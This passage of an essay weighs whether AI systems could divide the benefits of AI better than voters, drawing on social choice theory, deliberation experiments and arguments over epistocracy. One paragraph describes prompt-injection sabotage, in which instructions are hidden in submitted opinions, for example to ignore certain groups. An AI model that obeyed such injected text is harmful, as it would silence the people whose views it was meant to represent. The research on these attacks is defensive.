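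In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both Hong and Page's model and the theorem they published with it. She gave a counterexample to the theorem as stated and argued that the corrected version adds little to its assumptions. Those assumptions ensure that for every point except the best one, some program can find a better point, so a group containing every kind of program always succeeds. The rival group consists of copies of the single best program, which sometimes fails. When Thompson reran the simulation, random groups beat groups of the best programs, but groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random group, which makes it hard to credit diversity with the random groups' success.

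A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models don't reliably show when. *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022) objects that the problem in the model is too crude, and offers a version in which ability plays a meaningful part. The model adds little to Landemore's argument, but the argument doesn't depend entirely on it, since it is plausible anyway that a committee of economists will overlook things that a nurse or a farmer would notice.

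One of Thompson's criticisms is that a program that checks all 2,000 points always finds the highest value, so no mixture of limited programs can beat it. This is especially relevant to machines because diversity helps searchers who can each examine only a few options, and it would help less if one system could examine far more options than any assembly could.

The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the value of each point, so an improvement found by one program is an improvement for all. People dividing a fund don't agree in this way, because more for one usually means less for another.

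### Giving people what they want

Suppose three regions with equal populations are dividing a fund of 100, and voters in each care only about their own region's share.

| Plan | North | Centre | South | A majority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | B, because Centre and South gain |
| B | 0 | 60 | 40 | C, because North and South gain |
| C | 45 | 0 | 55 | A, because North and Centre gain |

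The majority's preferences form a cycle, so there is no plan that the voters want most. Adding an equal split doesn't help, since North and Centre would vote to take South's third and share it. Every division can be defeated in the same way, because at least one region must get something, and the other two can vote to take its share.

The order of voting then decides the result. If the regions vote on two plans and then vote between the winner and the third, the plan that enters last always wins. An official or a machine that set the order could make any of the three plans win while counting every vote honestly.

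Such cycles are not inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that they should be common in large electorates if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but that even small departures from this assumption can make them much rarer. Meltzer and Richard's tax model had no cycles because it fixed equal shares in advance, people voted only on the rate, and each voter liked a rate less the further it was from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. A legislature could likewise avoid cycles by fixing a formula for AI benefits and voting on a single number, but somebody would have to choose the formula.

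Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other way of combining people's rankings works better than majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that seem reasonable to require of such a method.

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a collective ranking, which may include ties but no cycles.
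3. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
4. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everybody else wants.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method meets all five conditions. This applies to a machine as much as to an election, however much computing power the machine has.

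Requiring a method to work for every possible combination of rankings is too strict for some decisions. When selfish people divide a pie, nobody prefers a smaller slice, so the method doesn't have to handle that preference. But majority voting over shares of a fund fails even when this requirement is relaxed, because selfishness alone is enough to produce the three regions' cycle.

A better way out is to use more information than rankings contain. Peter and Paul would each prefer to get the next $1,000 himself, whichever of them is rich, so their rankings can't show who needs it more. Majority voting also ignores how much people gain or lose, so 51 people who would each gain $10 can outvote 49 who would each lose $1,000. A machine that could measure how much each person gains could combine these measurements into a consistent ranking of plans without making anyone a dictator.

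Arrow thought it made "no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that comparing different people's utilities is legitimate when judging voting rules. People make rough comparisons of this kind when they send an ambulance to a heart attack before a sprained ankle.

Even perfect measurements would leave a choice about how to use them. Suppose one plan leaves three people with wellbeing scores of 9, 6 and 1, and another leaves them with 4, 5 and 4. Someone who wants the highest total will choose the first plan, which scores 16 against 13. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off person will choose the second, even if both agree on every measurement. Treating a step from 3 to 4 as equally important for everyone is also a value judgement.

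Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, identifies three decisions the designers of any such system must make: whose values count (the boundary problem again), how to measure them, and how to combine them. Designers can't avoid these decisions by following society's values, because what counts as "society's values" depends on what they decide.

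### Whether fairness belongs to the result or the procedure

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described three ways a procedure can relate to a fair result. When two children share a cake, equal slices are fair regardless of how the cake is cut, and having the cutter choose last reliably produces them. A criminal trial also has a standard separate from the procedure, that only the guilty should be convicted, but even a careful trial can fail to meet it. In a series of fair bets, any result of honest play is fair, and there is no separate standard for judging the winnings.

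A machine might divide the benefits of AI better than voters if the task is like a trial, which tries to find an answer that is correct whatever the procedure. DNA tests improved on eyewitnesses in this way. But if the task is like a series of bets, where the result is fair because the procedure was, replacing that result with a machine's would be unfair, however attractive the machine's division looked.

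Few people hold either view without qualification. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that if only a fair procedure mattered, tossing a coin would be enough, since it gives each side the same chance of winning. Hardly anyone would want to settle a public budget that way, so people must also care whether the procedure tends to produce good decisions. But a person who received the right amount can still reasonably complain that nobody heard her case.

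A machine could meet some procedural demands better than officials do. It could apply the same rule to everyone, explain each decision and hear every appeal within an hour. But it can't make the final decision itself and also give everybody an equal say in it. People who think a fair division of the benefits requires an equal say will judge the machine's procedure worse than a vote, even if they prefer the division it produces.

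### What a better machine would still have to find out

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a good division of the benefits, a machine would need to know a great deal about the recipients to achieve it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among individuals, who know their own circumstances, and that no central planner could collect it all. For example, a farmer in Malawi knows that her roof won't last another rainy season, but that may not be recorded in any database.

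A capable system could ask her. It could hold long conversations with hundreds of millions of people in their own languages, which no legislature can do.

Asking people for their preferences works less well when they can gain by lying. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that somebody will sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences under any voting method that accepts all rankings, always picks a single winner, can choose among at least three options and is not a dictatorship.

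In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen people rank four uses for a fund, giving four points to their favourite, then three, two and one to the others in order.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheques | Schools | Clinics | Savings |
| 6 | Schools | Clinics | Savings | Cheques |
| 8 | Clinics | Schools | Cheques | Savings |

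Clinics beat schools by 52 points to 51. But if the voter who wants cheques pretends to put schools first and clinics last, schools win by 52 to 51, and she prefers that result.

To vote strategically, a voter would need to know how the others were going to vote, and under some methods the best way to misreport her preferences is very hard to calculate. AI advisers could reduce both obstacles. Lehtinen argues that strategic voting is beneficial if people vote realistically and success is measured by total utility. One possible reason is that voters give up their favourite for a compromise more readily when they care little about it, so the result reflects some of the strength of preference that rankings leave out.

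A machine might avoid the problem of people lying about their needs by predicting those needs from their spending, health records and messages. Many would object to the surveillance, and people could still mislead the machine by changing their behaviour. Once people learned that the fund paid more to those who bought cheap food, for example, some of the rich would start buying it too.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that greater capability can make this problem worse. A system that learns from past data treats the world as fixed, but people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to what it does. The more aggressively it exploits a pattern in the data, the more reason others have to change their behavior, and the sooner the pattern disappears. If a fund paid extra to towns where automation had destroyed jobs, people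 might register there, and local governments might stop trying to attract employers. Trivedi and colleagues add that machines can change their policies within days, whereas laws and habits take months or years. A system that revised its payments every week to stay ahead of such reactions would leave families unable to plan.

A published forecast can still come true when people respond to it, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the response. Herbert Simon showed this in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separately. Suppose some people stay away from the qualifying towns when they expect to share the money with more newcomers, so that if the system announces that s per cent of people will move there, 30 − s/2 per cent actually do. An announcement of 20 per cent then comes true.

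To find that number, the system has to know how people will respond. There may also be several forecasts that would come true, each with different winners. Trivedi and colleagues stress this point about stable outcomes in general. Choosing among the forecasts would be another decision about who gets what. Legislatures have to predict the same reactions and probably do so less well, so this difficulty reduces the machine's advantage but doesn't give voters an advantage over it.

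People may also not yet have the preferences that the machine is meant to learn. Few have a settled view on how to share trillions of dollars among workers, investors and foreigners, and several of OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions changed from one day to the next. Discussion gives people information and arguments they lacked. Some evidence from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue before answering questions, suggests that discussion also leads people to see a choice in terms of the same main dimension. This makes voting cycles less likely. A machine that collected opinions before any discussion could record them perfectly and still produce a result that the same people would reject a month later.

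An AI system could instead predict what people would think after discussion. Baum describes a more ambitious version, "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the system works out what values people would hold if they were as smart as it is. Nobody can directly check what people would think if they were that intelligent, but predictions about ordinary discussion are easier to test. Researchers could have a system forecast the conclusions of several citizens' assemblies, then hold the assemblies and compare the results. Some experiments already test whether AI can predict agreement or help to produce it.

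Success in those tests would justify some trust in forecasts about assemblies that nobody held. But the outcomes of real discussions depend partly on chance, such as who speaks first or who tells the most moving story. If 60 of 100 simulated assemblies chose equal payments and 40 chose payments by need, somebody would still have to decide whether to follow the 60, split the money or hold a real assembly.

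## Experiments that set AI against human collective decisions

An online game is the closest test of whether an AI system can share out money better than people can. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to design a rule for dividing a group's earnings. Players then voted between this rule and several others.

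### A game about sharing

Each group had four players. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Everyone privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund then grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among the players.

If the rule gives everyone an equal share, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 (a quarter of 1.6). Each player therefore does better by holding back, even though the group does best if everybody contributes. Contributions under this rule fell as the game went on.

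The AI's rule had three main rivals. The "strict egalitarian" rule splits the fund equally. The "libertarian" rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so someone who gives 4 out of 4 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and three poorer players put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

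| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The liberal egalitarian rule gives the rich player a reason to keep her coins, since she gets back only 3.9 for the 5 she gave. Even if everyone contributed everything, she would receive only 8.8 for her 10. Rich players did contribute less under this rule when the others were much poorer, which left less for everyone. The rule was still a strong opponent, and it won a computer tournament that Koster and colleagues ran among a family of rules that blend these three.

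Training the AI on live players would have taken too long, so the team first trained neural networks to imitate earlier players. These simulated players voted roughly as people had, favouring whichever rule paid them more relative to the coins they started with. The AI searched for the rule that won the most votes from them. New human players then tested that rule, and the team used their choices to improve the simulated players for the next attempt.

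The resulting rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. It compensates for an unequal start and penalizes free riders.

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the three rival rules, in varying order. They then voted on which rule to use in a final, paid set of rounds. The chance of playing under a rule equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically. Two smaller experiments, with 736 and 244 players, tested the AI's rule against a second AI and against human referees.

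| Rival | Share voting for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule from an AI trained on purely selfish simulated players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The narrowest of these wins, over the liberal egalitarian rule, disappeared when inequality was greatest. When one player had 10 coins and the others had 2 each, the AI's rule got 47.4 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

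The second AI learned to give most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The rich players soon stopped contributing, and the poorer ones ended up worse off as well. This is a small example of the problem Trivedi and colleagues describe, in which people change their behaviour in response to a system designed on the assumption that they wouldn't.

The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to give poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. Koster and colleagues consider them a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. But the referees were amateurs, and each decided alone.

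The experiment measured which rule players preferred after they had played under both. The AI proposed a rule, and the players decided by vote. No group of players discussed the problem and wrote its own rule, so the study doesn't compare an AI's decision with a collective one. It shows that an AI can draft a rule that voters prefer to some well-known alternatives. Koster and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't support "AI government", and they would leave the implementation of policy to elected representatives.

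A method that learns from majority votes can learn to sacrifice minorities. Koster and colleagues thought this less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged were always the majority, and suggested building in protections like those that laws give minorities. A vote on dividing the benefits of AI could easily sacrifice the disadvantaged, because the poorest claimants live abroad and would have no vote. They also have nothing to put into the fund, so a rule that rewards people for contributing is little help in deciding what they should get.

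People voting on AI benefits also can't try each plan for ten rounds before choosing, although a government could come close by running different plans in different regions. The trial "AI dividend" that OpenAI's commission suggested would have been a first step toward that.

A later experiment, reported in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), measured results more directly. An AI allocated resources from a common pool to players, who could either keep them or return them with interest. Players earned more in total under the AI than under simpler rules. The AI was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily gave less to people who had kept their share. The team studied the AI's behaviour and wrote an explainable rule that performed about as well and was more popular with players. A legislature could adopt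 a rule like that without putting an AI in charge.

### Statements that a group will endorse

Most other experiments concern words rather than money. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five.

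Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The machine applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show the group. The members then rank those statements and criticise the winner, and the machine writes new versions in response to the criticism.

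To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They gave the mediators some training and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised people's opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

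The AI did modestly better than people who weren't professional mediators. Participants judged only how much they liked a statement, and nobody checked whether it was true or wise.

Opinions within groups also moved closer together. The gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight points on average, equivalent to a 60–40 split becoming 64–36. This did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, opinions moved similarly when the human mediator's statement had won, so good mediation in general may explain the change.

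Minority views were fairly well represented. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the round of criticism. But opinion still shifted towards the majority more often than away from it.

The team then recruited 200 people who resembled the British population and had them discuss nine questions over three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no reliable sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, though with so few groups they could have missed a modest effect. Support for the asylum proposal went from a minority to a majority after a few hours without expert testimony or fact-checking, which is a reason for caution about letting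 such a process make permanent decisions.

The larger difficulty for AI benefits is that a statement can win wide support by leaving out the amounts. Almost everyone could endorse "the fund should help those in greatest need and also recognise those whose work made it possible", but the trustees would still have to decide how much the farmer and the novelist each get.

Speed is a more certain advantage of the Habermas Machine, which writes a statement in seconds. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys, a real dispute about who gets what. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in rounds of public consultation, and after 20 years they arrived at a ten-variable formula that doctors and patients widely praised.

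*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stayed away from an assembly on the benefits of AI, its members would poorly represent the public's views on AI.

### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for summarising a population's opinions in a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers, without requiring the whole group to agree. With 100 people and five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people.

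A language model uses what everybody has written to search for a statement that 20 of them would rate highly, trying to make the twentieth-highest rating as high as possible. The procedure assigns the statement to those 20, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. If the model's predictions were perfect, the final list would be mathematically guaranteed to leave no group of 20 or more people who would all give some other statement at least a certain rating while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

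Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy, using the opinions of 100 Americans to produce five statements. They showed the statements to a new sample of 100 and matched each person with one. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. That is an impressive result on such a divisive subject, but it measures how well people felt described. It doesn't show whether they could agree on one statement as the basis for law, and a country can have only one abortion law.

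Money is easier to divide than a law, so the idea might transfer well. Each group of 20 could direct a fifth of a fund, so even a minority that would lose every majority vote would control its share. The risk is that each group would give the money to its own members.

Vagueness is a problem here too, because nobody objects to a bland statement. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) uses a language model to rate, on a scale from 1 to 6, how many of the specific details in a person's opinion appear in a statement. An entirely general statement scores 1.

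### Predicting how people would vote

A language model that can predict which statement someone would like could perhaps also vote for her. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested the predictions such a "digital twin" would need in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 comparisons between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the two main candidates' programmes and included curbing tax evasion and privatising state companies.

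The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the choices of the rest from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In most cases the models also did better than simply assuming that people always favour the proposals of the candidate on their own side.

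An error rate of nearly one in four is high for someone's personal representative. If the mistakes were independent, a twin this accurate would cast all ten of a person's votes correctly only about 7 per cent of the time. Some models also often changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals.

The twins' mistakes cancel out across a large electorate only if they are equally common on both sides. All six models predicted the choices of liberals better than those of conservatives, and of graduates better than of people without degrees. Suppose that 55 per cent of voters are conservatives who all want cheques and 45 per cent are liberals who all want better services. If twins are right about 65 per cent of the conservatives and 80 per cent of the liberals, cheques will get just under 45 per cent of the twins' votes and lose. These accuracy figures are invented,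 but a gap of this kind could reverse a real result.

The models were more useful for filling gaps in a survey. The answers of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, or about 13 people, accounted for only roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the proposals' popularity among all 267. Adding the models' predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75 per cent. The gain was much smaller when the survey already covered a quarter of the volunteers.

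These models were small by today's standards, and newer ones would probably predict better. Researchers have since moved on to having digital representatives talk to one another. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes this because, however fast an AI mediator works, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, builds digital versions of Swiss political parties from their members' legislative records, partly to see whether these versions reflect a wider range of the members' views than the parties' official statements do.

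Gudiño-Rosero also studies sabotage by "prompt injection", in which someone hides an instruction to the AI in what looks like an ordinary opinion, such as an instruction to ignore everyone who wants payments abroad. With billions of dollars at stake, many people would try this. He uses data from a British deliberation experiment to examine how the success of these attacks depends on the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric, and finds that reasoning makes the systems more robust.

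Groups of AI agents also seem to agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle, and replaced each participant with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. Between 24 and 57 per cent of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how they were scored. In the two comparisons designed to treat people and agents most alike, the rate for the AI groups was 34 to 44 percentage points higher. About a fifth of the people had never posted anything, while the agents almost always did.

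The puzzle has a correct answer, and Shao also found that agreement within the AI groups was not associated with accuracy. If nearly all of a developer's 100 simulated assemblies on AI benefits reached unanimity, the developer would have little reason to expect the same of real people.

Using AI to help people talk may work better than using it to simulate them. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the best of several candidates when the relevant facts were scattered among the members. An AI that facilitated the group as a whole brought out more information about the best candidate than one that helped members individually. In half of the groups facilitated as a whole, at least two people ended up with information about all of that candidate's outstanding qualities. Sharing these facts makes it possible for the group to use them, but members may still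 ignore them.

### The machine's own judgement

In all of these experiments, people supplied the opinions and the AI worked with those opinions. A system that divided AI benefits by itself would need good judgement, including about what would happen if it paid one group and not another.

Forecasting gives the clearest evidence, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that asks people and AI models the same questions about the future. It uses Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A 70 per cent forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101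 for the best model. Many models already scored better than the median forecast from the general public. The institute's trend line projected that AI would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, so the gap may be small or gone by now.

AI's forecasts are probably already more accurate than those of ordinary voters. That gives voters a good reason to consult them, though voters would still have to decide how much each person's claim should count.

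*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes, then worked out what values would best explain their choices. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they had a stable scale of values. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value lives differently depending on the country, trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Weights like these could greatly change how money is divided. Suppose a system divides $1,100 between two people who have no other income, assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, and gives the first person's wellbeing ten times the weight of the second's. The weighted total is highest when the amounts are in the same ratio as the weights, so the first person gets $1,000 and the second $100.

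But it isn't clear that GPT-4o has these values. A model forced to choose between two groups of people can't answer that their lives count equally, so small biases in how it responds to the wording may look like a ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested survey methods of this type and found that the cultural values a model seems to hold vary greatly with the format of the question, and that small changes in method can alter the conclusion. Even so, a system that weighs lives differently depending on the wording of the question is no safer to put in charge of a fund than one with a fixed bias.

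Mazeika and colleagues suggested retraining models to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and reported that this reduced political bias in the model they tried. Given Shao's results, a real assembly looks like a better source of those preferences. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, make the broader point that designers have no established science for choosing the goal of a system that governs a society. Koster and colleagues dealt with this by making votes the goal, which is reasonable in a game where everyone affected has a vote.

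### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies had a group vote on how to share a real windfall and compared the result with an AI system's division of the same money. None followed up with the losers to see whether they accepted an AI's decision as readily as a vote.

A developer could pay for such a study by offering 100 towns $1 million each. With the towns' consent, half of them, chosen at random, would divide the money by a vote, and an AI system would divide it in the rest. Two years later, researchers could compare poverty, satisfaction and the number of complaints. The study would cost about as much as OpenAI's two $50 million funds for American charities combined. The results wouldn't show which of these outcomes matters most, and people might react differently to money they needed to live on.

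Evidence from elections is limited. Gudiño and colleagues mention an "AI mayor" that stood for office in Tama, a city of 150,000 people near Tokyo, and received 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. They also cite a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of participants would approve of giving an AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. People may much prefer an AI adviser to an AI ruler, or voters may just have doubted these particular candidates.

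### Whether AI belongs in the decision itself

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reviewed many of these projects and concluded that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They sort the uses of AI into summarising what people say, aggregating their opinions, representing people by predicting their votes, and facilitating discussions. They argue that a society needs fair and transparent procedures to reconcile competing interests when power and resources are unequal and people disagree deeply. In their view, AI should not replace those procedures or automate parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves. They would rather use language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold their leaders to account.

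Their objection is most convincing against digital twins that cast votes. Nobody can fully explain why a model predicts that a particular voter would prefer cheques to clinics, while anyone can understand and check a count of ballots. The objection also has some force against milder uses. Lazar and Manuali point out that a summary selects and combines opinions, and that at the limit it turns many views into a single output, which makes it a way of deciding. The Habermas Machine discards most of its drafts before anyone sees them, and whoever controls the options can often control the result.

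Tessler and colleagues (2026) think that designers can build fairness into the system. The Habermas Machine's voting rule is explicit, so people can inspect it and replace it, for instance with one that gives more weight to minorities. Because the rule uses rankings, nobody gains influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But a language model predicts those rankings, and Tessler and colleagues admit that such models are opaque and unpredictable. They want tools that continually check whether the predicted rankings are faithful, which nobody can verify until such tools exist.

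A better reply to Lazar and Manuali is that people already do much of this work. For example, when Anthropic consulted the public about a chatbot's rules, staff merged and reworded the statements. Lazar and Manuali accept that officials who read thousands of submissions to a consultation probably lose information and introduce biases. An AI summary that outsiders can rerun and criticise might well improve on that, as long as people still make the decision.

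Others object to the aim of the Habermas Machine. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection in 2024, when they said that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it because it reports everyone's position fairly. A fund's trustees could use such a statement to understand their dispute, but they would still need a vote or another procedure to settle it.

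In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) question whether there is a collective will for a machine to discover. Polls, elections and language models all produce representations of what the people want, and the result depends partly on the method. In their view, some representations are reasonable because they respond to real changes in opinion and help people see themselves as a group, but none is the collective will itself. They would use AI summaries to guide people's decisions, and they warn against making the summaries binding or using them to justify decisions politicians have already made.

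These experiments recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer called Multivac interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern. If Multivac's predictions were always correct, holding the election might seem like a waste of time.

But if the result depends on the method, an election is also only one possible representation of what people want. Revel and Pénigaud therefore need a reason why elections should bind people when predictions should not. Part of the answer is that voters take part in an election and can reconsider before they choose. They also know how they voted, whereas someone whose digital twin has voted for the wrong plan may never learn that there was a mistake to correct.

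A system could deal with some of this by showing each person the vote it predicted for her and letting her change it before the count. If most people checked, this would be an ordinary election with pre-filled ballots. Otherwise, the predictions would decide the result, and how the developer trained the model could matter more than what voters thought.

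## Whether better judgement gives a right to decide

Even if a superhuman system would divide the benefits of AI better than any electorate, people could still ask why they have to accept its division. David Estlund splits the argument for epistocracy into three claims.

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever the voters happen to choose.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
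3. Those who know better should have authority over the rest.

Many democrats reject the first or second claim, but Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts both. Anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust believes that some political decisions are better than others, and nearly everyone thinks some people are terrible judges of politics. He rejects the third claim, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

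People obey doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon who is certain an operation would help is still not allowed to perform it on someone who refuses. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise alone is enough.

### Who has to accept the expert

Estlund requires anyone who holds power over others to have a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. An objection can count even if it is mistaken, but not if it is crazy or vicious, so a racist can't block equal rights by rejecting them. An atheist who doubts that the pope knows God's will is neither crazy nor vicious, so Catholics may not force their doctrine on him by citing the pope's knowledge, even if the pope has that knowledge. In a debate on Cato Unbound, an online magazine, Estlund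 added that the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics.

The hardest case for Estlund is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give everyone a vote and educated people extra ones. In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), he grants that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself better, but denies that everyone must therefore accept extra votes for the educated when education is uneven. If mostly rich white men go to university, giving graduates extra votes also gives more weight to the blind spots rich white men tend to share.

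Officials could correct for this by giving the extra votes to a sample of graduates that matched the population by race, sex and class. A doubter might reply that the sample could still contain too many racists, since racism is hard to measure, or even that it could have some damaging trait nobody has thought of. Estlund thinks even this last worry is reasonable, given how often privileged groups have ruled badly, and a single reasonable objection is enough to defeat the proposal.

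He treats self-interest as a special case of the same problem. If graduates' interests were a random sample of everyone's, their extra votes would favour no group. Extra votes do harm when graduates want different things from other people, such as lower taxes on high salaries.

Estlund thinks democracy can meet his requirement, and compares it to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a convict just because he disagrees with the verdict. The verdict binds him even if it is wrong, because trials tend to convict the guilty, but it wouldn't bind him if the court had drawn names from a hat. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, and better than the other procedures that all qualified points of view could accept. It doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure, so a more accurate machine would not by itself end democracy's authority.

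### Whether the requirement is fair

The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Cato Unbound that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He suspected that Estlund's argument was circular, since only popular government passes the test if "reasonable" just means popular. Caplan regards many of the average American's economic views as "at least moderately crazy and vicious", and he asked how wrong a majority could be before it lost its right to rule.

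Estlund doesn't define "reasonable" by popularity, since racists would be disqualified even if they were a majority, and a lone atheist would not be. But he deliberately leaves open where the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable views lies, so his theory is incomplete more than circular, and Caplan's question has no definite answer.

In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan argues that an objection to one form of government fails if it would rule out every plausible form. He says Estlund's worry about graduates applies equally to voters. Mulligan concedes that crowds can be wise, as Condorcet's jury theorem suggests. But Caplan found in surveys that ordinary Americans underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and a reasonable person could believe that such shared biases outweigh the wisdom of the crowd. By Estlund's standard,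 that reasonable doubt would rule out democracy too.

Estlund answers that unequal votes place some citizens permanently and formally under others, which needs a justification that equal votes do not. Mulligan replies that Americans already live under officials who make rules without answering directly to voters. He adds that if all coercion needs a justification, the default should be no government at all. The comparison with officials is unconvincing, because a legislature chosen by equal votes can take away the officials' powers. Mulligan is more convincing when he asks that a reasonable objection have some evidence behind it, because anyone can object to any government on the ground that it might have an unknown flaw.

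Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), points out that the traits that accompany education could also be good. If graduates were less racist than other people, giving them extra votes would improve decisions for that reason as well as because of their education. He also notes that nearly everyone already accepts a mild epistocracy, in which adults make laws for children. Estlund concedes that children are an important challenge to his argument.

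Lippert-Rasmussen denies that expertise is enough for authority, because the available options can depend on who decides. Suppose people pay $400 billion in tax when they have voted on how to spend it, but only $200 billion when a machine decides, because more of them hide their income. If each dollar does 50 per cent more good under the machine, its $200 billion does as much good as $300 billion spent by vote, so the vote does more good overall. This argument works better for taxes than for a windfall that a developer already holds, since the choice of procedure can't shrink the windfall.

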